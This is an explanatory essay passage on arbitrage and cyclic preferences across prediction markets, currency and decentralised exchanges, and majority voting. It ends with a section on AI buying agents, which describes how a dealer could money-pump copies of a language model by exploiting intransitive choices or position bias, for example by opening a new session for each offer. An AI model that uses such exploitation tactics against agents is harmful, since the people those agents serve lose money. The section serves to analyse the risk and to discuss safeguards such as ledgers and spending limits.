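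Platforms can shrink the discount by returning some of the money early. Suppose a market has eight outcomes and seven of them are almost impossible. A NO share in one of the seven might cost 96 cents if its holder had to wait for the market to settle. But the conversion tool lets someone with all seven NO shares exchange them for $6 in cash and a YES share in the eighth outcome, worth 96 cents, so each NO share is worth $6.96 ÷ 7, or 99.4 cents. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain shares in these linked markets cost closer to $1, especially when there were many outcomes. Paying interest may have a similar effect. Prices were closer to $1 on Kalshi, which pays interest on customers' collateral, than on Polymarket, though the two platforms also differ in their users and fees.

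### The same event on two platforms

A trader can also buy YES on one platform and NO on another. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) matched questions across ten platforms and found that about 6% of more than 100,000 events were listed on more than one. Even for the most heavily traded matches, prices typically differed by 2–4% from what they should have been after trading costs.

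The trader first has to check that the two questions are the same. Polymarket and Kalshi both took bets on the highest temperature in New York, but one used a weather station at LaGuardia Airport and the other used one in Central Park. Someone who bought YES on one and NO on the other could lose both bets if the stations recorded different highs.

Contracts on the 2024 presidential election had a similar problem. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump paid if the major news networks declared him the winner, while Kalshi's paid if he was inaugurated. A trader who bought YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would get $1 if Trump won and took office, or if he lost and didn't. The trader would get $2 if the networks declared Trump the winner but he never took office, and nothing in the very unlikely case that they declared him the loser but he took office anyway.

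Before election night, the gap between these two contracts averaged about 3 cents after costs and sometimes stayed near 7, even though people traded over $4 billion of them. A trader with YES on one platform and NO on the other has to wait for both contracts to settle, because he can't redeem the pair for $1 as he could if both shares were on the same platform. Kalshi's contract didn't settle until the inauguration in January. Legal restrictions also kept many people from using both platforms.

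The gains could be large for someone able to wait. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always bought the matched pair with the highest annual return and held it to the end before buying another. The simulated trader made 1,219% in 800 days over 15 trades, or about 19% per trade. However, this calculation used past prices and estimated costs, and it does not show how much money anyone could have invested before the gap closed.

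Many traders would rather bet on which platform is right. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what such bets would have earned in 2024. Trusting Polymarket's prices and betting against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential race. In the races for governor, the same strategy would have lost money and the reverse would have made 23 cents per dollar. Because these bets covered only a few elections, the results could easily have gone the other way, unlike the gains from a complete basket.

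### Who collects the money and who pays

A few accounts collect much of the profit. In the larger estimate, the top ten accounts made $8.2 million, or 21% of the total. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of nearly $500 per transaction. In the smaller estimate, ten accounts made about 75% of the profit from conversions. This makes sense if most opportunities are tiny or last only seconds, because someone with a program that watches every market can collect thousands of them.

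The median profit per conversion also fell, according to Gebele and colleagues, from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 20 cents later that year and in 2025, and to 8 cents by early 2026, and more conversions lost money. They think increasing competition is a likely reason. Large profits don't always reflect skill. The researchers left out three accounts that made $381,748 in seven minutes in December 2025 because the trades looked like transfers between related accounts. That profit was more than their estimate for the entire year to April 2025.

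The people on the other side of an arbitrage trade may never notice what they lost. Suppose three people sell the football shares for 46, 27 and 24 cents when their true values are 47, 28 and 25. Each has given up one cent on average. But after a home win, the first seller is down 54 cents and the other two are up 27 and 24 cents. None of them can see the one-cent loss in that result, so they have less chance to learn from it than the subjects in the arbitrage experiments, who took a guaranteed loss within minutes.

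Someone who made all three offers would lose 3 cents for certain if people accepted them all. He would be the incoherent bettor of the Dutch book argument. A prediction market is one of the special settings where such a person is easy to exploit, because he publishes his prices and nobody has to find out what he believes. The buyers don't need to be arbitrageurs, since he loses the same 3 cents if three football fans each take a different offer. The two Polymarket studies trace the accounts that gained, so we can't tell from them how often one person made all the offers.

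*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines about a day of trading in Polymarket's bets on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, gained $45,300 overall, while retail traders lost $66,700. These figures include all trading gains and losses, so arbitrage may account for little of them.

The wait for payment can also make long shots a bad buy. When a NO share on the return of Jesus costs 96 cents, a YES share costs about 4 cents. The NO buyer earns roughly what a savings account would pay, while the YES buyer almost certainly loses everything. Gebele and Matthes suggest that less sophisticated traders buy long shots like this anyway. If so, their losses pay the NO buyers for having money locked up, even if none of these traders holds contradictory beliefs.

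## Price cycles in currency markets and decentralised exchanges

A trader who buys a full basket of shares on Polymarket may wait months for his dollar, but a currency trader can complete a triangular arbitrage in seconds. He changes euros into dollars, dollars into Swiss francs and francs back into euros, and ends up with more euros than he started with. This is the closest that any inconsistency found in markets comes to a cyclic preference, because the euros he gets back are interchangeable with the ones he gave up, and the three exchange rates form a circle like the three swaps that took an agent from A back to A.

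### When a circuit pays

A circuit of three trades makes money if

r1 × r2 × r3 × (1 − fee)^3 > 1

In a cycle of three trades, each r is the number of units of the next currency that the trader gets for one unit of the currency he holds, before the fee. If the rates are consistent, their product is 1. A fee of 0.3% per trade multiplies this product by (1 − 0.003)^3, or about 0.991. A product of 1.08 therefore becomes 1.070 after fees, a gain of 7.0%, but a product of 1.005 becomes 0.996, a loss of 0.4%. The trader breaks even at a product of about 1.009, so he can't profit from an inconsistency smaller than about 0.9%.

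Banks that deal in currencies charge mainly through the gap between their buying and selling prices. For example, a bank might buy euros at $1.4085 and sell them at $1.4086. If we multiply the rates a trader would actually get at each step of a cycle, the product already includes this charge and is normally just under 1.

### Banks' exchange rates

Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, looked for products above 1 in four weeks of second-by-second prices from October 2005. In the two circuits through the euro, dollar and Swiss franc (one in each direction), they found 10,018 opportunities with an average length of about two seconds, so a gap was open for only about 1% of the time. Sixty per cent lasted a second or less, and 95% lasted five seconds or less. (For the circuits through the yen, the paper gives two different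 totals, 11,367 and 17,314.)

An earlier study by Aiba and colleagues found price gaps between the euro, dollar and yen 6.4% of the time in 1999. But it used indicative prices, which banks publish as a guide and don't have to honour. Fenn and colleagues used prices at which a trader could have dealt.

The gaps were also small. In the franc circuits, 94% were worth less than one basis point, or $100 on a trade of $1 million. In one example, a trader could get $1.2065 for a euro and 115.72 yen for a dollar, and buy a euro for 139.60 yen. Making all three trades would multiply the trader's euros by 1.000116, a profit of €1,159 on €10 million. If the bank buying the dollars will take only $10 million at that price, the trader can start with no more than €8.29 million, and the profit falls to about €960.

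The trader may also complete only part of the circuit. He sends three orders at once, and by the time they arrive, a faster trader may have taken one of the prices or a bank may have withdrawn it. He then holds a currency he didn't want, and selling it typically costs him about 1.5 basis points. A completed circuit earned less than half a basis point on average, so Fenn and colleagues calculate that he would have to complete about four in five to break even.

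They then simulated a trader who staked €1 million on every yen opportunity. If every circuit had succeeded, he would have made just under €400,000 in four weeks, before an estimated €102,000 in fees. If he had completed the circuit for every opportunity that lasted more than a second but for only 80% of the shorter ones, he would have made about €100,000, all of which would have gone on fees. Even 80% is unrealistic when many traders are competing for the same prices.

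The gaps had been easier to exploit a few years earlier. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets*, studied binding prices on EBS, a large trading platform, from 1999 to 2010. They assumed that an order would always succeed if the price had not moved against the trader a second later, but only some of the time if it had. Under this assumption, a trader who attempted every opportunity could expect a profit after costs before 2005, but a loss afterwards. In 2005, EBS let many more banks connect their computers directly to its system. By 2010, 80–90% of opportunities disappeared within a second.

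It is less clear that arbitrageurs closed the gaps. An opportunity can disappear because somebody takes it or because a bank corrects its price first. Ito and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that profitable trades became more frequent just after an opportunity appeared, but they call this evidence only suggestive. Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng (2019), in *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading*, argue that gaps became rarer because trading programs competing to offer the best price made it harder for gaps to arise, not because programs found and exploited them. The competing programs also create some gaps by accident.

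Large gaps may still open when a currency moves suddenly. *Detecting correlations and triangular arbitrage opportunities in the Forex* (2019) finds possible opportunities around the Swiss central bank's 2015 intervention and the Brexit referendum. However, recorded prices alone can't show that anyone could have traded at them.

### A circuit through three pools

On a decentralised exchange, people trade cryptocurrencies through programs on a blockchain instead of through a company. Many of these programs are automated market makers, each of which holds a pool of two currencies, sets prices by a public formula and must accept every trade that fits it. Liquidity providers supply the currencies, share the trading fees and can withdraw their money when they like.

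A common formula keeps the product of a pool's two token stocks constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B, so the product is 1,000,000. A trader puts in 10 A, of which 9.97 count after a 0.3% fee. The pool must then keep 1,000,000 ÷ 1,009.97 = 990.13 B, so it pays out 9.87 B. Each unit of A buys less B as the trade gets larger.

Now add a second pool for B and C and a third for C and A. The third pool holds slightly too much A, so the product of the three rates is 1.08. Starting with 10 A, the trader goes round as follows:

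| Pool | Stocks before the trade | Puts in | Takes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 A and 1,000 B | 10 A | 9.87 B |
| B and C | 1,000 B and 1,000 C | 9.87 B | 9.75 C |
| C and A | 1,000 C and 1,080 A | 9.75 C | 10.39 A |

He gains 3.9%, not the 7.0% that the fee test gives, because his own trades move each price against him. The test is exact only for very small trades. If he started with 30 A, he would get back only about 29.5 A.

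The blockchain removes one risk that the currency trader faced. A trader on a decentralised exchange can put all three swaps into a single transaction, which either goes through completely or has no effect, so he can't get stuck with B or C. However, he may have to pay extra to get his transaction processed before a rival's.

### How many circuits traders complete

On decentralised exchanges, as on Polymarket, researchers can count the circular trades that traders completed as well as the price gaps. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) describes how to find the programs that make these trades. The method traces the order of swaps within each transaction, checks whether the sender made a profit, and excludes trades that go through ordinary routing services, since a customer's purchase may also pass through several pools.

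Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cyclic Arbitrage in Decentralized Exchanges*, counted 292,606 cyclic trades on the exchange Uniswap over eleven months. The trades brought in more than $138 million before transaction fees, or about $470 each. The best untaken opportunity was persistently worth more than one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, or about $4,000, so competition had not eliminated every profitable cycle.

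Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, searched several exchanges and found 1,151,448 arbitrage trades between December 2018 and August 2021, with a total profit of $277 million. More than 90% involved only two or three markets. In a two-market trade, the trader buys a currency in one market and sells it in the other, so the total includes many trades on simple price differences as well as three-currency circuits.

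The gains were much smaller on the Polygon blockchain. In *The Origins of MEV*, Seoev, Belousov and colleagues (2026) found 360,026 arbitrage trades there in four weeks of March 2026, worth $334,799 in total, or an average of 93 cents each. They also counted trades between two pools, and one of their examples made 24 cents. Such a trade would lose money on a blockchain where a transaction costs several dollars, so the lower average doesn't prove that prices on decentralised exchanges have become more consistent since 2021.

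Seoev and colleagues report that the top 1% of arbitrageurs took 80% of this money. Some of these researchers work for a firm whose affiliate runs arbitrage programs.

### Who loses

The trader who traded through the three pools gained 0.39 A, but not all the liquidity providers lost. If A, B and C each sell for $1 elsewhere, the providers in the first two pools gained about 13 cents each, since each pool took in more than it paid out. The providers in the third pool lost 65 cents by paying $10.39 for $9.75 worth of C. If C instead sells for $1.08 elsewhere, the third pool's price was right, and the providers in the second pool lost by selling C too cheaply. The three rates show that at least one price is wrong, but not which one.

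A pool's price changes only when somebody trades, so a wrong price is usually just out of date. *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) found more circuits between ether and two dollar-linked currencies when prices were volatile, and notes that every such circuit requires at least one pool whose price doesn't reflect all the relevant information. *A Dynamic Equilibrium Model for Automated Market Makers* (2026) found that past prices on Binance, a large conventional exchange, help predict prices on the Ethereum blockchain, but found no significant effect in the other direction.

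A pool can lose from an outdated price even without a circuit. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) measures this loss by comparing the pool with an imaginary investor who makes the same trades at the prices on a large exchange. Suppose a pool with no fees holds 100 ether and $200,000 in a dollar-linked currency, so its price is $2,000. The price elsewhere rises to $2,100. An arbitrageur buys 2.41 ether from the pool for $4,939, which raises the pool's price to $2,100. He then sells the ether elsewhere for $5,061, making a profit of $122.

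If the price elsewhere then returns to $2,000, a second arbitrageur sells 2.41 ether to the pool for $4,939, although it is worth only $4,820 elsewhere. The pool again holds 100 ether and $200,000, as it did at the start. The imaginary investor, who sold at $2,100 and bought back at $2,000, is $241 ahead, which is the amount the two arbitrageurs have made between them. Unlike the victim of a money pump, the providers have only missed a gain, and the prices never formed a cycle.

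Fees reduce these losses because arbitrageurs ignore the smallest price gaps. In *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023) show that when fees are low and blocks are frequent, arbitrage profits are proportional to how often an arriving arbitrageur finds a profitable trade. If that happens a quarter of the time, arbitrageurs make about a quarter of what they would without fees.

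When a customer's trade moves the price, the customer bears the loss. Suppose somebody who needs ether in a hurry buys so much from one pool that the pool's price rises well above the price elsewhere. An arbitrageur then sells ether to the pool until its price comes back down. The customer has overpaid, the arbitrageur collects the difference, and the liquidity providers earn fees on the purchase. Foucault, Kozhan and Tham draw a similar distinction for ordinary currencies. They call an arbitrage opportunity "toxic" if it arises because some dealers react to news more slowly than others, and "nontoxic" if it comes from temporary buying or selling pressure.

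On Polygon, Seoev and colleagues traced 96.7% of the opportunities in a twelve-hour sample mainly to a single earlier transaction. In one case, an ordinary swap created the gap, and two arbitrageurs took part of the gain before a third arrived. Careless customers may not pay for most of these profits, because the earlier transaction could instead have come from someone updating one pool after a price change on Binance. That would leave the other pools out of date, and their liquidity providers would pay.

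### Why the gaps stay small

Currency markets and decentralised exchanges both have exchangeable goods and a continuous supply of offers. Every trader can see the prices and a program can check every cycle of trades, so nobody needs to choose offers to suit a particular victim. Trading costs are low enough for traders to profit from large price gaps, but not from small ones. The two markets differ mainly in whether the party with the bad price keeps accepting trades. A bank can withdraw its price in a fraction of a second, but an automated market maker has to execute any trade that fits its formula.

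The liquidity providers could withdraw their money from the pool, but they may not notice that they are losing to arbitrageurs. Milionis and colleagues studied a large Uniswap pool of ether and a dollar-linked currency, where daily gains or losses of over $10 million were common. Changes in the price of ether accounted for 99.991% of the variance in the providers' returns, and fees and losses to arbitrageurs accounted for the other 0.009%. A provider who watched only his daily balance would therefore learn almost nothing about how much he was losing to arbitrageurs.

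The pools' prices become consistent even if no provider learns anything, because every trade changes a pool's stocks and therefore its price. An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, will make the same three swaps again on the same terms. In the three-pool example, the trader makes the most by putting in about 11.6 A, which earns him 0.40 A. This lowers the product of the rates from 1.08 to about 1.009, where the fees cancel any further gain. The remaining 0.9% gap lasts until another trade widens it, and then somebody usually takes the profit quickly. On Polygon, 99.3% of the exploited opportunities that the researchers could trace had arisen no more than seven blocks, or about 14 seconds, earlier.

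## Majority votes that cycle, and the people who set the agenda

Traders with consistent preferences can together post prices that form a circle, and voters with consistent preferences can produce a cyclic majority. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max sit on a committee that has to choose one of three options, and they rank them as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
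| Kim | A | B | C |
| Lee | B | C | A |
| Max | C | A | B |

On a three-person committee, Kim and Max prefer A to B, Kim and Lee prefer B to C, and Lee and Max prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Political scientists call an option that beats every other in a two-way vote a Condorcet winner, and this committee doesn't have one.

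### How the order of votes picks the winner

Committees often vote on two options first and then put the winner against the next one. If members always vote for whichever of the two they prefer, a chair who controls the order can get any result:

- To get A, the chair starts with B against C. B wins, then loses to A.
- To get B, the chair starts with A against C. C wins, then loses to B.
- To get C, the chair starts with A against B. A wins, then loses to C.

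Each time, the chair puts the option he wants to a vote last. He needs to know that the majority's preferences are cyclic, but not in which direction, because the last option wins either way.

Members who look ahead can upset this plan. If the chair wants A and starts with B against C, Lee can see that B would lose the second vote to A, his last choice, but that C would beat A. He therefore votes for C over his favourite, B, and C wins both votes. A chair who expects this can still get A by keeping B for the second vote. Max then votes for A over C in the first vote, because C would lose to B, his last choice. The chair therefore has to know both the direction of the cycle and whether his members look ahead.

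*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) describes a large body of theory which holds that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over people who vote sincerely, but much less over people who vote strategically. That theory covers only agendas like the three above. The article shows that other kinds, which are common in Congress, give the setter more influence even over strategic voters.

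### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied voters who choose from a whole space of policies, such as every possible split of a budget. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. According to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a summary of the paper, either some policy can survive every majority vote or all policies belong to a single cycle. If they form a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can lead voters from any policy to any other, as long as voters sincerely back the option they prefer in each vote. Such cycles are normal with two or more dimensions, because a policy is unbeatable only if voters' ideal policies lie symmetrically around it.

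For example, suppose Kim, Lee and Max are deciding how much to add to spending on schools and roads. Kim wants no change, Lee wants $6 million more for schools only, and Max wants $6 million more for roads only. Each judges a budget by its straight-line distance from the one they want. The committee starts with $2 million more for each, and the chair makes four proposals:

| Change for schools, roads ($ million) | Distance from Kim's ideal | From Lee's | From Max's | Votes for the proposal |
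|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 (start) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| +3, +3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Lee, Max |
| +3, −2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 | Kim, Lee |
| −3, −1 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 7.6 | Kim, Max |
| +7, +8 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 7.3 | Lee, Max |

The committee ends up spending more on both schools and roads than any of its members wanted. All three would rather have the budget they started with, so a fifth vote could take them back to it. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such paths exist even when voters don't judge policies by distance, as long as their preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

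If the members knew all four proposals in advance and looked ahead, they would keep the first budget. If they accepted the first proposal, they would end up settling on the second, which has $3 million more for schools and $2 million less for roads. Kim and Max both prefer the first budget to that one.

A setter's power over sincere voters is also limited. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving policy towards the centre of voters' ideals is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Policy also stayed near the centre in Ferejohn and his colleagues' model of random proposals.

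### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a chance to try this on a large flying club they belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club was about to choose its aircraft, and they could help shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had left a few hundred possible fleets, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about them. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

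Plott and Levine broke the decision into a series of questions, in an order designed to produce the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose such a fleet. In their laboratory experiments, groups' choices also largely followed the agenda. They concluded that it is sometimes possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though they did not yet know how widely this holds.

A series of questions can steer a group's choice even without a cycle, as an invented example shows. Suppose three of a club's seven members want only small planes, three want only large ones, and one wants a mixture. The first six all have a mixture as their second choice, and the seventh prefers small planes to large. A mixed fleet would beat either alternative by four votes to three. But if the club first votes on whether all the planes should be the same size, six members may vote yes, each hoping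 to get the size they like. Small planes then beat large ones by four votes to three, so the members who wanted large planes have helped bring about the result they like least.

### How often majorities cycle

If every voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three candidates, the chance of a cycle in a large electorate is 8.77%. A second standard model gives 6.25%. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, compared these predictions with monthly surveys in which Germans rated politicians from −5 to 5. Rankings inferred from the ratings produced a cycle in about one in 881 groups of three politicians.

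Van Deemen's 2014 survey of the research gives a much higher figure, with cycles in 25 of 265 elections from studies published between 1955 and 2010. This share is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if they find a cycle in it. Van Deemen considered the practical importance of cycles unsettled.

In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) avoided this problem by using every suitable election in a large international survey project, 253 in 59 countries. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared once they weighted the sample to correct for groups of voters who might be under-represented. *BallotRank* (2026) uses real ballots from 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates.

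| Count | Cases | Cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Deemen's survey | 265 elections | 25 | 9.4% |
| Barbaro and Kurella | 253 national elections | 1 | 0.4% |
| *BallotRank* | 538 American ranked-choice elections | at most 2 | 0.4% |
| Song | 181,579 groups of three politicians | 206 | 0.1% |

The figure for the American elections is an upper bound on cycles because it counts every election without a Condorcet winner, and a tie can also leave an election without one. A cycle did occur in a Minneapolis council election in 2021, when voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab, all by narrow margins. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found another in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister.

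Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs a free online voting service, found them in 17% of its non-political polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. They also seem more common when the options don't lie on a political spectrum. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers all kinds of rankings, including races in which each stage counts as a voter. In 86% of these "elections", one option beat all the others, and in another 8% at least one option was unbeaten. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, which is possible only if there is a cycle. For rankings of cities, the same calculation gives 35%.

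### Riker against Mackie

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that cycles and manipulation are common enough to make majority decisions a poor guide to what the people want. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence for cycles in them was mistaken or weak.

One disputed case is a 1956 bill to help American states build schools. The House of Representatives adopted an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell that denied the money to segregated schools, and then voted down the amended bill. The House therefore preferred the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended one. Riker believed it also preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete the cycle. If so, opponents of the spending could have killed the bill by voting for the amendment.

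But the House never voted on the original bill against no bill, so Riker had to infer how that vote would have gone. Mackie disputes the inference. If the original bill would have failed too, having no bill was the Condorcet winner and the amendment didn't change the result. Many legislative cases have the same gap, because a body that votes on options in sequence leaves some pairs untested.

Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie "greatly overstates" the case against Riker. He also rejects the idea that discussion before a vote removes cycles, because he sees no good theoretical reasons or solid evidence for it. The newer counts support Mackie on national elections but are weaker evidence about legislatures, where someone may have drafted an amendment to split a majority. The flying-club example also suggests that Riker could be right about manipulation even if he was wrong about cycles.

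### What keeps people from using cycles

Voters often agree on which options are extreme, even when they disagree about which is best. In the committee's cycle, each of the three options is somebody's last choice. If nobody had ranked B last, majority preferences could not have cycled. In large electorates, some people rank even a centrist party last, but usually too few to create a cycle. The closest three-way contest Barbaro and Kurella found was in the Netherlands in 2017. The centre-left party D66 led one rival by only 15 of 938 respondents, and that rival led the third party by eight. But fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last, and the researchers almost always found a Condorcet winner when they repeatedly resampled the data.

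Under rules against reopening votes, a committee can't reconsider an option it has rejected, so three options allow only two votes. The agenda setter can still choose the winner, but can't bring the committee back to its starting point to repeat the cycle. The same rules make the setter's victory harder to undo.

Other rules limit what members may propose. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considers voting on one dimension at a time. If our committee votes on schools and roads separately, Kim and Max block any increase for schools, and Kim and Lee block any increase for roads. The budget stays at Kim's ideal and the cycle disappears. Lee and Max would both prefer $2 million more for both schools and roads, but the rule prevents them from proposing the two increases together.

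Giving one person the sole right to propose also stops others from using a cycle, but that person can profit even when there is no cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, analyse an official who makes a single spending proposal. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level fixed by law. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend $100 per household and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The official can then get nearly $160 approved if the fallback is $40, and nearly $200 if it is zero.

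### What a group loses

In a mass election, voters choose once, and nobody selects a series of offers for them. A committee or legislature comes much closer to meeting the five conditions. It can often replace one policy with another, its chair may be able to choose the proposals, and holding another vote takes little effort. But its rules may limit how often proposals can be repeated, and members who look ahead may stop accepting them.

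A group can lose without any money changing hands. The budget that adds $7 million for schools and $8 million for roads is a dominated choice, because all three members preferred the budget they started with. But if the chair only picks the winner from A, B and C, the choice isn't dominated, because each option is one member's favourite. The chair then helps some members at the expense of others.

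A setter could also take money directly. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max have $30 each, and a treasurer proposes how to divide the money among them and may keep whatever is left over. He first proposes $45 for Kim, $45 for Lee and nothing for Max, and Kim and Lee vote for it. He then proposes $46 for Kim, nothing for Lee and $1 for Max, and Kim and Max vote for it. Finally, he proposes nothing for Kim, $1 for Lee and $2 for Max, and Lee and Max vote for it. After three majority votes the treasurer has $87 of their $90, although members voted only for proposals that gave them more than they had at the time. He would lose it all if any member could propose going back to $30 each.

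## AI agents that buy, sell and bargain

Several companies now offer AI agents, built on language models, that search for products, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf. A committee may need weeks to vote its way round a cycle, but a program can accept three offers in a second. If an agent had cyclic preferences and received offers that quickly, even random offers would soon take it round the cycle.

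### What changes when software does the trading

Sending repeated offers to a software agent costs almost nothing, and the agent can answer at any hour. Software also lowers the cost of finding and agreeing on a deal, but somebody still has to deliver a new sofa and take the old one away. Because software doesn't make the goods themselves more exchangeable, an agent that trades shares or concert tickets is more exposed to a money pump than one that orders groceries.

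Offers that fit an agent's preferences become cheaper to design when many agents are copies of one model. Suppose an exploiter spends F on finding a cycle in the model's preferences, and then earns g from each copy that he leads round it. With N copies, his profit is:

N × g − F

A trader who spends F to learn the preferences of a model with N copies spends F/N per copy. He would never spend $900 to study one customer who would yield $1.80. But if 500 copies each yielded $1.80, he would recover his $900 and profit from every further copy.

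This calculation assumes that the copies behave alike. They share the same training, but each also responds to its owner's instructions and to whatever else it has read. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of movements in share prices. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B received each question in five separate sessions and gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. However, its forecasts became less consistent with each other when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, so the remark must have changed some answers. If only one copy in ten has the cycle that the exploiter found, he needs 5,000 copies to break even.

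An agent that keeps no record of earlier sessions may make the same losing trade repeatedly, whereas an automated market maker's price changes after every trade. People in the arbitrage experiments soon became consistent, but they could remember the earlier rounds. A simple ledger would give an agent similar protection. If the agent checks before each purchase whether it has recently sold the same thing, it can refuse to complete the cycle without changing its preferences.

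The owner can also limit the agent's spending or insist on approving each purchase. If each swap costs the agent $1, a $5 limit stops the pump after five swaps. This protects the owner better than it deters the exploiter, who could still collect $5 million from a million copies of the agent. But because the copies share one model, the developer can protect them all with a single update once somebody notices the trades in a log.

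### Cycles in models' choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). A model might have to choose between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

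To look for cycles, the researchers took three portfolios at a time and counted the cases in which a model chose the first over the second and the second over the third, or the reverse. They then checked whether its choice between the first and third was consistent with those two choices. A model that made the last choice at random would complete a cycle half the time. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect score.

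| Model | Chains that closed into a cycle | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a clearly worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14.3% | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 4.3% | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 3.2% | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.6% | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Four of the twelve models produced no cycles, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku exceeded 4.3%. Its figure may rest on fewer chains than the others, because the researchers capped some larger tests to save money. All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available.

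The models did much worse at ignoring things that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds between the original two had changed by a factor of about 15. But the order of preference usually stayed the same, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that the instability shows only when a model is close to indifferent.

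They see no economic consequence in the position bias, because a model that picks the first of two identical portfolios gets the same portfolio either way. But a dealer might be able to exploit the bias with two different goods of nearly equal value. Suppose an agent values A and B equally, except that whichever is listed first seems worth 5 cents more. The agent starts with A. The dealer lists B first and charges 2 cents for the swap, then lists A first and charges 2 cents to swap back. The agent has A again and is 4 cents poorer, although it has no cyclic preference among the goods.

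The cycle counts wouldn't reveal this position bias, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before scoring. A dealer can choose the order that suits him, but he would have to keep his fee very small if the bias disappears as soon as one option is noticeably better.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found stronger evidence of inconsistency. They had seven models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items of each kind. They repeated every comparison with different wordings and in both orders. The models violated strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter of the two tests that biologists use on animals, by more than random error around a single ranking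 could explain. This was still true when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately.

As with the jays, a model can fail the strict test without its choices forming a cycle, but some of the models' choices did form one. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

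Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on one of them for each answer. Its combined answers can then form a cycle in the same way as a committee's votes. They fitted a model with the following form:

chance of choosing i over j = sum, over rankings k, of (weight of ranking k) × (chance of choosing i over j under ranking k)

For the moral dilemmas, the fit gave DeepSeek-R1 14B the equivalent of almost five equally weighted rankings, and Gemma 4 31B only one. The researchers claim that the models choose as if they had these rankings, but don't claim to have found the rankings inside them.

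If they are right, a dealer's income from exploiting an agent depends on how often the agent changes rankings. Suppose the agent ranks A, B and C as Kim, Lee or Max does, each a third of the time. If it draws a new ranking for every offer, it accepts each trade in the cycle two times in three, so a dealer who repeats refused offers needs an average of 4.5 offers to complete the cycle. If it keeps one ranking for the whole session, it makes at most two trades and never completes the cycle. The dealer would therefore do better to open a new session for each offer.

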